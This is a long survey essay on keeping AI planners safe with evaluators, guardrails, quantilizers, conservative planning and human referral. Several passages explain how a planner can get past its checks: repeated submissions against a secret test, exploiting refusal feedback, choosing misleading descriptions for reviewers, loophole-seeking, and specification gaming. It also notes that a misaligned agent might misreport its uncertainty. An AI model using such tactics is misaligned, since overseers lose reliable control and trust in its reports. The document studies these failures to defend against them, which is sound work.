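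In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) found a method whose error rate still falls toward zero for any finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then showed that, in the best possible trade-off, the number of mistakes times the number of ordinary abstentions is roughly $dT$, so halving the mistakes means doubling the abstentions.

Both results assume that the adversary chooses all its cases in advance, but a planner can learn from each verdict. Blanchard and colleagues have weaker results for adversaries that adapt. For linear classifiers with $p$ features, their limit on mistakes over $T$ cases includes a term proportional to $p^5\log^5 T$. With ten features and a million cases, that term is about 50 billion if we ignore the constant, far more than the number of cases.

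Al Makdah and colleagues proved that wider abstention regions improve robustness but worsen ordinary performance, and they also worked out where to widen them. In the best arrangement, extending any edge of the region slightly prevents the same number of errors on attacked inputs for each ordinary input lost to abstention. But finding that arrangement requires knowing the distribution of attacked inputs, which changes when the planner changes.

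### Giving hypotheses different weights

Under a unanimity rule, a far-fetched hypothesis can block a verdict as easily as a likely one. A Bayesian evaluator instead assigns each hypothesis a probability and updates it as data come in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an evaluator as a guardrail for AI agents. The guardrail is one use of the paper's "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part of the system generates theories about the world, and another uses them to estimate probabilities. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes various harms and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people.

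Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to have no goals so that it won't deceive people or try to influence events. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, it could make some of its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They expect the guardrail to become more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution.

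Averaging risk over hypotheses can hide a serious danger that only one of them predicts. Suppose hypotheses with a combined probability of 97% imply that an action is harmless, and one with a probability of 3% implies that it is certainly harmful. The average risk is 3%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit allows the action. A more cautious guardrail would block any action that is too risky under at least one plausible hypothesis.

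The cautious rule has a guarantee much like the one for unanimity. Let $w_0$ be the guardrail's initial probability for the true hypothesis. The updated probability can fall below $\delta w_0$ only if the data are more than $1/\delta$ times as probable under the weighted mixture of all hypotheses as under the true one. When the data come from the true hypothesis, the chance that this ever happens is at most $\delta$. So if the guardrail counts every hypothesis with a probability of at least $\delta w_0$ as plausible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it never allows an action whose risk under the true hypothesis exceeds the limit, however the planner found that action.

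The difficulty is that many hypotheses may count as plausible. If the true hypothesis started with a probability of one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, any hypothesis with a probability of at least one in 100 million can block an action. When a planner proposes new kinds of action, at least one such hypothesis will often block them.

The guardrail also needs a concept of harm, which may be vague even if the guardrail's theories about the world are excellent. Bengio and colleagues say it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behavior formally without listing every case. They also warn that a planner with a lot of computing power could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions.

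### How well the theorems fit planning

The guarantee for unanimity fails if the true concept isn't among the hypotheses. The four labels in the interval example also fit "prime numbers", since 3 and 19 are prime and 1 and 28 aren't. If people had primes in mind, an evaluator that considers only intervals would wrongly accept 12, because every interval that fits the labels contains it.

Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that the true concept is among them, but it also gives the evaluator more reasons to abstain. If every possible set of numbers is a hypothesis, the evaluator accepts only its own positive examples. The designer therefore has to rule out some concepts in advance, and the guarantee depends on the true concept not being one of them. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) showed in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that when no hypothesis is perfect, abstention can let a learner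 match the best available one, including its mistakes.

A wrong label can also rule out the true concept. If the true interval runs from 2 to 20 and someone labels 25 as positive, the evaluator accepts everything from 3 to 25. A planner that seeks the largest number then picks 25.

Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected some inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' arguments and extended their approach to random label errors, but only for concepts with a single cutoff. With such errors, the learner can no longer discard a hypothesis because of one label. Goldwasser and colleagues found that even rare errors weaken their kind of guarantee. If the best hypothesis disagrees with 1% of labels, no method can guarantee that mistakes and refusals of ordinary options both stay below about 3.5%.

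All these models also assume that the evaluator has enough information to determine the right answer. If a poisoned burrito has the same recorded features as a safe one that people approved, all the hypotheses accept it.

Even if every assumption holds, the evaluator may accept very little of what the planner proposes. Goldwasser and colleagues limit abstentions only on options like those in training, and Goel and colleagues don't count abstentions on injected cases. An evaluator that abstained on every new option a planner proposed could meet both guarantees. In the interval example, a planner that maximizes the number can get only 19, which people had already approved.

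An evaluator can be certain about new options when its hypotheses have enough structure. Li and colleagues describe a traveler who pays for each road according to which of three features it has, without knowing the price of each feature. Suppose the traveler pays 3 for a road with all three features and 1 for a road with only the first. If the prices add up, the traveler can subtract to find that a road with only the other two features costs 2, even though no such road has come up before.

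A planner will often rely on this kind of assumption. Suppose the options are prescriptions with two features, the dose of a painkiller and the dose of a sedative. Doctors have approved a full dose of each drug with very little of the other. If the hypotheses are boxes, they all accept full doses of both, and a planner that optimizes for the strongest effect will choose that combination. None of the approved examples include it, and it could be fatal if the drugs interact.

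## Can limits on the planner make up for an imperfect evaluator?

A designer who can't improve the evaluator can still restrain the planner. The planner could choose an accepted option that falls short of the best one, keep to familiar methods, give less weight to uncertain rewards, or submit fewer options. All of these limits give up some reward, and how much safety they add depends mostly on whether the planner stays near options that people have already checked.

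### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of options that people trust, ranks them by payoff, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. It imitates the trusted distribution when $q=100\%$ and approaches an ordinary maximizer as $q$ shrinks toward zero.

Let the trusted distribution $\gamma$ be the accepted options in the running example, 2.5% of which are false acceptances. A quantilizer with $q=10\%$ picks only from the top tenth, so options there become ten times as likely as before and all others get probability zero. In general, the probability $Q(x)$ of picking option $x$ is at most $\gamma(x)/q$. Adding this up over the set $F$ of false acceptances gives

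$$Q(F)=\sum_{x\in F}Q(x)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_{x\in F}\gamma(x)=\frac{\gamma(F)}{q}.$$

The false acceptance share therefore grows from 2.5% to at most 25%. At $q=2.5\%$ the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer restricts the share. The proof doesn't use payoffs, so the limit holds even if every false acceptance has a higher payoff than every core case. The table compares the limit with the actual share when payoffs average 2 for false acceptances and 0 for core cases, as in the earlier example.

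| $q$ | Limit on false share | Actual false share | Average payoff of core cases picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.9% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 25% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 2.5% | None | 43% | 2.5 |
| 1% | None | 63% | 3.0 |

An 18% error rate is still far too high for most purposes. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% at $q=10\%$, the designer needs an evaluator with a false acceptance share of at most 0.1% on the trusted distribution. Certifying that share with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 accepted options without an error, ten times as many as certifying a share of 1%.

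The same argument limits expected harm, however the designer measures it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times the harm from the trusted distribution for $q=10\%$ and 100 times for $q=1\%$. Among strategies that respect such a limit, quantilizing gets the highest payoff.

But this calculation can't count benefits against harms. Suppose the payoff leaves out 100 units of harm from one ordinary option in 100, and 100 units of good from another one in 100. Under the trusted distribution, these cancel out on average. A quantilizer with $q=10\%$ might pick the harmful option 10% of the time and never pick the beneficial one, for an average loss of 10 units. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the part of the designer's goal missing from the payoff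 has an upper limit. If that part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

### Where does the trusted distribution come from?

Demski and Garrabrant find it appealing that a quantilizer can rely on a class of actions without relying on any one action in it. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable risk. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. A system told to cut cancer deaths would then be unlikely to do so by spreading another fatal disease, because people rarely do that. It would also be unlikely to hand the job to a maximizer if the distribution made that rare too. But a very accurate model of a person may put nearly all its probability on a single action, leaving the quantilizer little to choose from.

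For a planner and evaluator, the obvious source is whatever generated the options that people checked. A different generator may produce mistakes that are harder to detect, and then the measured 2.5% no longer applies. The generator also has to produce good options reasonably often. If only one in a million of its accepted options is good enough, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a million to find it reliably, and the bound is then too loose to guarantee anything. Quantilizing suits a designer who wants something moderately better than usual, such as a cheaper burrito, but it is little use for inventing something new.

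Quantilizing limits the planner less over long plans if each step is quantilized separately. With ten steps at $q=10\%$, a particular sequence can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. This matters when steps are dangerous in combination, as with the painkiller and the sedative. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the quantilizer's known weaknesses.

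A variant replaces the fixed fraction with a fixed reward threshold. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) visits every state, then settles in one picked at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. If 1,000 states qualify and at most 20 of them have corrupted rewards, the agent ends up in a corrupted one at most 2% of the time, whereas a maximizer could end up in one every time. The variant works well when many good options are above the threshold, but badly when most options above it score that high only because of errors.

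Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed payoffs, all of which ordinary optimizers exploited. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right, and under the optimizer it stayed on the wrong hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the optimizer did so. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers on every task.

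Carey's quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, at $q=1\%$, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained to copy the top demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair on this evidence.

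### Why a softer limit is weaker

Developers of language models more often use a penalty for moving away from the original model. They usually measure the move by KL distance, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes its outputs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the KL distance for best-of-$n$ as

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 1.4 for $n=10$. Best-of-10 also has the quantilizer's guarantee, because the winner has to be among the ten options drawn, and any particular option is among them with probability at most $10\gamma(x)$.

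A limit on KL distance alone gives no such guarantee. Take a false acceptance that turns up once in a million accepted options. A planner that picks it 10% of the time and otherwise follows the trusted distribution has a KL distance of only

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\ln 0.9\approx1.06.$$

The planner has moved less than best-of-10 as measured by KL divergence, yet it picks the bad option 100,000 times as often as before, while best-of-10 could pick it at most ten times as often. A KL limit restricts the average change, so a planner can stay within the limit and still make one mistake far more likely.

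Even so, some restraint of this kind can be much better than none. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect measure of how good outcomes are. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that knows nothing, unless its objective contains a very large amount of information about what people want. In the simplest case, nobody knows beforehand which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to rank a safe outcome first in each of many possible sets of attainable outcomes. If 1% of outcomes are safe and there are a million possible sets, reaching a safe outcome half the time takes at least 2.3 million bits of information about people's preferences.

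They then prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the objective may contain, there is some objective and some strength of optimization for which the optimized policy does better on average than a harmless starting policy, when a KL penalty keeps it near that policy. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that strength. The earlier impossibility result assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about others, or only about others in the same known group. But a concept learned from examples is useful because it carries over to new cases, so that result is probably too pessimistic for an evaluator that generalizes well.

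### Familiar means

A quantilizer limits how strongly the planner optimizes when choosing among options. Conservative planning also restricts the methods it uses to carry them out. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is a system that makes burritos by buying and cooking ingredients, even if it could build them with nanomachines. Another is a game character that can fly but stays on the ground while moving a box, because the human players in the training examples did.

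Limiting the planner to familiar steps helps with facts the evaluator can't observe. How something was made is evidence of its hidden properties, so a burrito cooked from shop ingredients is unlikely to contain poison, even if the evaluator can't detect it. The limit can also block a plan whose result another safeguard failed to catch. In Arbital's example, a flaw in a measure of side effects leads the system to plan to turn everything within reach into pink cars. The limit would block this plan because it involves taking stars apart, which no approved plan has ever done.

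A planner restricted to familiar methods gives up better ones unless someone approves them. Familiar methods can also be bad. Yudkowsky imagined a conservative planner that produces smiles with existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. Scale matters too, since buying tortillas is familiar but buying every tortilla in the country is not. And nearly any plan looks familiar when broken into small enough steps. A fraud and an honest purchase, for example, may use the same keystrokes. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a step, and a strong planner will search for loopholes in that definition too.

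### Ranking options by a cautious estimate

In pessimistic optimization, the planner ranks its options by the low end of each payoff estimate. Suppose a familiar recipe has an estimated payoff of 10, give or take 1, and an unusual one has 14, give or take 6. A planner that uses the estimates themselves picks the unusual recipe, while a pessimistic planner compares 9 with 8 and picks the familiar one.

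The reason this can work is simple. Let $f(x)$ be an option's true value and $L(x)$ a lower estimate that never exceeds it. If the planner picks the option $\hat x$ with the highest lower estimate, then for any alternative $x$,

$$f(\hat x)\ge L(\hat x)\ge L(x)=f(x)-\bigl(f(x)-L(x)\bigr).$$

The planner's choice is worse than any option $x$ by at most the gap between $x$'s true value and its lower estimate. So the planner does nearly as well as the best option whose lower estimate is close to its true value, and large overestimates elsewhere do no damage. But the lower estimates have to be right for every option the planner might consider, and a search will find the options for which they are wrong.

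One use is offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones to correct its mistakes. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that the learner currently favors and raises the estimates for actions in the record. Conservative objective models do something similar for design problems, such as choosing a protein, when only a fixed set of designs has measured results. During training, the system starts from the measured designs, searches for ones that the model rates too highly, and lowers those ratings. This resembles how Hein and colleagues searched around noise images for confident mistakes and trained their classifier not to make them.

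In Singha's 2026 grid-world experiments, CQL didn't reduce visits to the trap squares. The traps actually gave 4 points per visit, and caution about uncertain rewards doesn't help when the reward is known exactly but is wrong.

The planner can be pessimistic about the concept as well as the payoff. In the tea example, the evaluator gave a drink with 50 g of sugar an even chance of still being tea. If it allowed for an even-chance point anywhere from 40 to 50 g and used the least favorable value, 40 g, the planner at the 99% threshold would stop at 17 g of sugar instead of 27 g. If the true even-chance point is 40 g, this would reduce the chance that the drink isn't tea from 6.9% to 1%. But the artificially sweetened syrup would still pass, because every version of the evaluator measures only sugar.

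*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how such methods must strike a balance between never acting, which is safe but useless, and maximizing expected payoff, which will sometimes turn out very badly. Conformal prediction can help strike this balance when the uncertainty is about a fact that the decision doesn't change. Suppose it narrows a patient's illness to two possibilities and includes the true one 95% of the time. A doctor can choose the treatment whose worse result across those two is best. If the payoffs for each illness are right, the actual result will be at least as good as that worse result 95% of the time.

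The guarantee still holds when the doctor searches among treatments, because the illness is the same whichever treatment the doctor considers. A planner is in a less favorable position because it is uncertain whether the chosen option is a core case, and that is a different fact for each option it tries.

### How many attempts should the planner get?

If an evaluator has a 1/4 chance of accepting a bad option on each independent try, the chance that it accepts the option at least once is 37/64 (about 58%) after three tries and about 94% after ten. Allowing only one decision per option prevents such retries, but a planner can still submit many different options.

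*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* limits the total risk with an error budget. Suppose the system makes at most $M$ selection decisions, counting rejections, and the chance of a false selection at decision $i$ is at most $\delta_i$ whatever has happened before. Then the chance of any false selection in the whole run is at most

$$\delta_1+\delta_2+\cdots+\delta_M.$$

To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 decisions, the designer can allow each decision a risk of one in 100,000. If nobody knows how many decisions there will be, the designer can allow half the total risk for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on, but each later decision then needs a stricter check.

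Each $\delta_i$ must hold *whatever has happened before*, so the evaluator needs fresh randomness. The planner must commit to an option before the system draws the random test cases or judges for it. If the planner could see the draw first, it could choose an option that happens to pass.

If a secret test is reused, a planner can get past it by submitting many candidates. In one of the paper's examples, there are $N$ possible tasks, the test secretly uses one of them, and each of $N$ candidates can do only one task, a different one for each candidate. Any given candidate passes with probability $1/N$. But after $j-1$ failures, the next candidate passes with probability $1/(N-j+1)$, and a planner that submits all $N$ is certain to get one through. With 1,000 tasks, a limit of 20 submissions keeps the chance that any candidate passes to 2%.

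The information the planner gets from a refusal also matters. Suppose a planner makes no random choices, stops at the first yes, and otherwise receives only "blocked". It is then working through a fixed list, so 20 submissions can involve only 20 options. If it also receives whether each refusal was a no or an abstention, its next submission can depend on that, and it could reach any of over a million options within 20 submissions. Suppose each bad option has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting some flaw in the evaluator. Adding up the risks gives a limit of 20 in a million for the fixed list, but no useful limit when the planner can tell a no from an abstention. Operators can record the reason for each refusal without giving it to the planner.

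None of this corrects a mistake that the evaluator makes every time. To choose between an old system and a proposed replacement, the paper adds an allowance for the difference between the test and real use. On a scale from −1 to 1, a test might always report a gain of 1 when the replacement makes things worse by 1. More testing would only make the false result look more certain. An allowance of 2 would block the replacement, but the test data can't show that the allowance needs to be that large.

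### Does a filter have to be as accurate as a target?

In 2025, in the eighth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument that an AI system's own motives must match human values exactly because strong optimization turns small differences into disasters. He largely accepts this for a system that tries to bring about the best possible long-term future, but not for one that rejects dangerous actions and otherwise follows instructions.

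Carlsmith compares sorting unfamiliar photographs of cats with making the most cat-like image possible. Sorting seems to require a less accurate concept of a cat, because nothing pushes that concept to its extreme. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, without looking for the most honest action. So an AI system might have a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still reject the same lies that an honest person would in every situation it actually meets.

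Carlsmith offers this as an intuition and asks for more rigorous arguments either way. The experiment by Reznik and colleagues gives it some support, since classifiers made fewer mistakes on pictures that the search had aimed at other classifiers. But even on those pictures, the classifiers agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

The main objection he considers is the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. If a system has a strong reason to do something that a rule forbids, it will look for the most similar thing the rule allows. For example, a system forbidden to lie may mislead people with true statements, and if that loophole is closed, it will move to the next one.

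Carlsmith replies that the worry is greatest when the system has a huge number of routes to what it wants, and that people can reduce that number by limiting its access and abilities. The filter then has to work only in the situations the system can face. He also points out that the problem would arise even for a system with a perfectly human concept of honesty, since some harmful plans may involve no dishonesty. The problem is therefore separate from the concept's accuracy, but it remains. He is fairly hopeful that people can name the worst kinds of behavior in advance, describe the general principle behind them, and use other AI systems to look for gaps. He adds that if the system does end up maximizing a slightly wrong concept of honesty in its actions, the result may be odd without being an attempt to seize power.

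He also rejects absolute prohibitions, because a system that can never take the slightest risk of breaking a rule may become useless. He prefers rules with a large but finite weight. In a planner, this would replace the filter with a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh. The planner-evaluator design keeps the absolute rule, even though this leads to many refusals.

The nearest-neighbor problem is worst for a list of forbidden things. A list that bans only botulinum still allows ricin. A conservative evaluator starts from approved examples and refuses whatever is unlike them, so it also blocks most neighbors of a blocked option. A bad plan then gets through only if the evaluator has a flaw, such as failing to measure sweetener. Carlsmith's reply about limiting options is also strongest for this kind of evaluator, since a planner that can order ingredients only from an approved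 list may never be able to exploit the flaw.

The planner's search still selects for the filter's mistakes at full strength when options outside the concept have higher payoffs, the planner can reach a wide range of options, and it can keep searching until one passes. With the payoffs in the running example, the option with the highest payoff among 1,000 accepted ones falls outside the concept about 88% of the time, even though the planner never tries to raise the evaluator's score.

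A designer can find out how often this happens by running the planner in simulation without the evaluator and having people check its first choices. Suppose the first choice is plainly a core case on 95% of tasks, as when a delivery planner picks the fastest ordinary van. On those tasks, the planner gains nothing by leaving the concept. If the other 5% had the 88% error rate, the overall rate would be 4.4%, and nearly all the errors would come from kinds of task the designer could identify. The designer can then quantilize, require familiar methods and allow only a few submissions on those kinds of task.

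## What should happen when the evaluator abstains?

Nearly every safeguard so far makes the system refuse more often, and each refusal leaves a task undone. When the evaluator abstains, the system can drop the doubtful plan, refer the question to a person, or try to extend the concept to cover the new case. The referral can come from a separate monitor or from the system itself seeking guidance.

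Noticing the doubt is probably easier than deciding how to respond to it. A system that reasons about plans may show signs of trouble beyond the signals an evaluator can use on a single option. Its estimate of a plan's value may swing between good and bad as it considers different parts of the plan. Judgments that normally agree, such as whether a plan is honest and whether it is helpful, may conflict. The system may also encounter a situation that its world model treats as extremely improbable. But these signs don't show what the doubt is about, and the right response depends on that.

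### Dropping the plan

A system that drops every doubtful plan may do nothing. This is often harmless; a system that designs solar panels, for example, can sit idle for a week without hurting anyone. The danger is that developers will probably lower the threshold until the system becomes useful, and the remaining caution may not be enough. In the tea example, developers whose customers want a sweeter drink might lower the threshold from 0.999 to 0.99, which would make the planner's choice about ten times as likely to be something other than tea.

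Doing nothing also has to be safe. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda on how AI systems should act in unfamiliar situations, treats abstention as following a fallback policy that people already know to be safe. Some situations have no such policy. For example, a driverless car that stops whenever it is in doubt will sometimes stop in the fast lane, where stopping is dangerous. Chow's rule also requires less confidence for acceptance as the loss from abstaining rises. If a false acceptance has a loss of 100, the rule requires 99% confidence when abstaining has a loss of 1, but only 40% when abstaining has a loss of 60. The system therefore requires the least confidence in an emergency, and a planner that leaves its proposals until the last minute faces a lower threshold.

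Sometimes every available option is borderline. Suppose a system chooses care for an unconscious patient and may act only on plans that clearly respect the patient's wishes, which nobody knows. Operating and not operating are then both borderline. If the system does nothing, it has in effect chosen not to operate, without the evaluator's approval. Plaut argues that an AI system should leave risky decisions like this to a supervisor, who may decide to take the risk. The evaluator shouldn't learn from that decision, or it may start to count borderline plans as clear cases.

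An evaluator that refuses everything unfamiliar also rules out good things that are new. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. Doctors later learned to stop and restart hearts, so an AI police officer using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons. A conservative evaluator trained on the treatments of 1850 would presumably have refused open-heart surgery, however many lives it could save.

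A designer could allow for this by lowering the bar when more is at stake. If an option brings a benefit $B$ when it is a core case and a harm $L$ when it isn't, acting beats doing nothing when

$$p>\frac{L}{B+L}.$$

With $L=100$, the bar is 99% for a benefit of 1 and 50% for a benefit of 100. But the planner's estimate of $B$ is subject to the optimizer's curse. Overestimating an option's payoff also weakens the check on it, so $B$ should come from a source the planner can't influence.

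### Asking a person

A simple monitor could stop the system whenever it detects doubt and show the case to a human reviewer. This works well for an image classifier, because the reviewer can look at the image. The plans of a very capable system may be much harder to show. A printout of billions of internal activations would mean nothing to the reviewer, and a short summary might leave out the doubtful part. A person explaining something can adjust to what the listener has understood so far, which a simple monitor can't do.

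The monitor also has to request help at the right time. Plaut and collaborators tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nothing distinguished the goal of collecting it from the goal of reaching the right-hand wall. The agent learned to collect the coin about 95% of the time, but when the researchers moved it, the agent went to the wall instead.

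The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. Two simple rules worked best. The agent either asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability, or asked with a fixed small probability at every step. More elaborate detectors, including ensembles, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level.

The fixed probability works because an agent with the wrong goal takes longer to finish, which gives it more chances to ask. At 1% per step, the agent has a 63% chance of asking within 100 steps but only a 10% chance within 10. In CoinRun, running to the wall before asking does no harm. But the rule would offer little protection against a plan that did its damage in the first ten steps.

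When no expert is available, a system can quit the task. Plaut and collaborators gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools, and another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Each model did every task once with no mention of quitting, once with a brief note that it could quit, and once with instructions to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Compared with no mention of quitting, the instructions raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03, while the brief note raised average safety by 0.17. Part of the gain from the instructions may come from the reminder to be careful, which the experiment didn't test separately with a safety prompt that left out quitting.

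### What the guarantees for asking assume

Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every kind of action and learn from the results. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 forever and one that gives 0 forever. It can't find out which is which without risking the bad outcome, so trial and error can't guarantee a good result.

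A mentor can solve this problem by demonstrating the right action. Plaut and collaborators proved that, under several assumptions, an agent can then do almost as well as the mentor in the long run, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero. The result holds even if some errors are irreversible and the agent can never start again.

- A mentor is available whenever the agent asks.
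- What the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, though less reliably as the similarity decreases.
- The agent can measure the similarity between situations exactly.
- The set of possible policies is simple enough to learn, which the theorem expresses as a finite VC dimension or a related measure.

Plaut calls the exact measurement of similarity unrealistic, and a planner could do the most damage by exploiting errors in that measurement. An evaluator that measures only sugar would rate artificially sweetened syrup as very similar to unsweetened tea, so it wouldn't ask the mentor. The agent also aims to match the mentor's performance, so if the mentor can't detect a poison, the agent can serve it and still meet its guarantee.

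A second theorem, from Liaw and Plaut, covers an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains for a reward of 0. If it abstains, it doesn't find out what the policy would have earned. The theorem assumes that the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation and that rewards change only gradually with distance from it. For example, if the reward there is 1 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, the policy can lose nothing at a distance of 0.5 and at most 5 at a distance of 3.

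The agent uses limits of this kind to decide how far from familiar situations it can risk experimenting. Within that range, it follows the policy until it has enough evidence that doing so is harmful. Beyond that range, it always abstains. In the long run, its average reward approaches that of the best possible choice between acting and abstaining.

This approach suits a system that can tolerate some mistakes, because the agent learns by making them. The assumption about gradual change doesn't hold well for poisons, since a trace of botulinum toxin can make a good burrito deadly. The theorem also assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, but a planner finds its proposals by searching.

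### Who judges the doubtful cases?

Even if the system asks, the answer is only as good as the judge. Christiano wanted to rely on a judging process that people can run, rather than hope that an AI would apply "burrito" to new cases as people intend. The obvious thing to do when the evaluator abstains is then to run that process.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how powerful the judge must be. Christiano thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system that makes the burritos. If the judge examines a random 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times the producer's resources on each and still use half as much in total. Random checks are useful in training, where a system learns from average results, but they don't stop an unchecked burrito from being poisoned.

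An abstaining evaluator can instead send the judge the cases it finds doubtful. If these make up 1% of all cases, judging them costs the same as random checks. But the planner influences how many there are. If half its proposals lead to abstentions, judging those cases costs 25 times as much as producing the proposals, and the operators will be tempted to judge less carefully.

The planner may also choose what the reviewer sees. A planner that wants approval for the artificially sweetened syrup could truthfully describe it as "tea with no added sugar". Suppose there are 20 accurate ways to describe a bad plan, and each independently has a 5% chance of misleading a particular reviewer. There is a 64% chance that at least one would mislead the reviewer, and a planner that can predict the reviewer's reactions will use it. This is best-of-N again, applied to descriptions. The reviewer therefore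 needs evidence the planner didn't select, such as a sample of the drink and a chemical test.

### A system that wants to ask

People trying to help someone usually ask questions without needing a monitor to make them. A system with similar motives could use all its abilities to notice doubtful cases, explain them well and learn when its supervisors want to hear about them. This would solve much of the communication problem.

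If the system asks for guidance when the evaluator abstains, it faces the same problem again, because "asking for guidance" is also a concept with borderline cases. The supervisor may be drunk, confused or dead. The system may ask a leading question and sincerely count the reply as approval. A separate monitor offers some protection if the system's motives are slightly wrong, but caution that comes from those same motives does not.

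An optimist can reply that a system whose goal really is to help people will also seek correction of its mistakes about what helping means. But a system that misunderstands what people want may also misunderstand their corrections. Neither argument shows whether small errors would shrink or grow over time.

Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut proposes building in caution during training by making the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that asking gives it useful information. This doesn't help with an agent that is already confident of the wrong objective.

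### Extending the concept

If new kinds of cases keep appearing, asking about them one at a time may never end. Franklin and colleagues want AI systems to extend the concept itself instead. They argue that, outside mathematics, human concepts refer to collections of features that tend to occur together. They call it "model splintering" when those features stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation then means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

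Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, gives a simple example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on the image and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then becomes able to change the text. Two rules fit the training pictures equally well, one based on the face and the other on the text. The system lists both and then either acts only where they agree or asks which one people meant.

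| Picture | Face rule | Text rule | Cautious verdict | Verdict once a person chooses the face rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "happy" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smiling, "sad" | Yes | No | Abstain | Yes |
| Unsmiling, "happy" | No | Yes | Abstain | No |
| Unsmiling, "sad" | No | No | No | No |

The cautious verdict is the unanimity rule that El-Yaniv and Wiener studied. Here, though, when the evaluator abstains, the person chooses between rules instead of approving a single picture, so one answer settles two whole kinds of picture.

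Finding the right rules to list is harder. Armstrong gives the example of images with one handwritten digit above another, labelled "zero" when both are zeros and "one" when both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a computer could use any curve in either digit to explain the labels. New images without labels can narrow the list. If many show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits. If the left and right halves of digits vary separately, the system needs different candidate rules.

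Armstrong regards asking a person as a stopgap for current systems and thinks that having the right candidate on the list matters more than choosing it. If a system already has both "happy people" and "videos of happy people" as candidates, he considers most of the problem solved. The system could also combine the candidates with diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms, so that neither is neglected completely. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and a smiling face takes 1 unit while a "happy" label takes 0.1. Maximizing the plain sum of faces and labels gives 1,000 labels and no faces, while maximizing the sum of their logarithms gives 50 faces and 500 labels.

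Filan's main objection is that a rule can be extended to new situations in too many ways. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer every day, so every day is new in at least one respect. The rule "a high bank balance is good" could be extended so that a high balance stays good, or so that it becomes bad once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Past that length, the two extensions have no verdict in common, and their average is zero. If the system requires unanimity, a reversed rule like the second would block everything.

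Armstrong replies that extensions that reverse for no reason deserve little weight, just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that gravity will reverse next Tuesday. People's other values don't behave this way, and people would reject such a reversal if asked. He concedes that conservative combination is only a placeholder and doesn't work for values that are directly opposed. The reply seems right about the blockchain, but it relies on human judgment about which changes matter, and the system would already need that judgment. Armstrong says that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail.

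### Does training preserve abstention?

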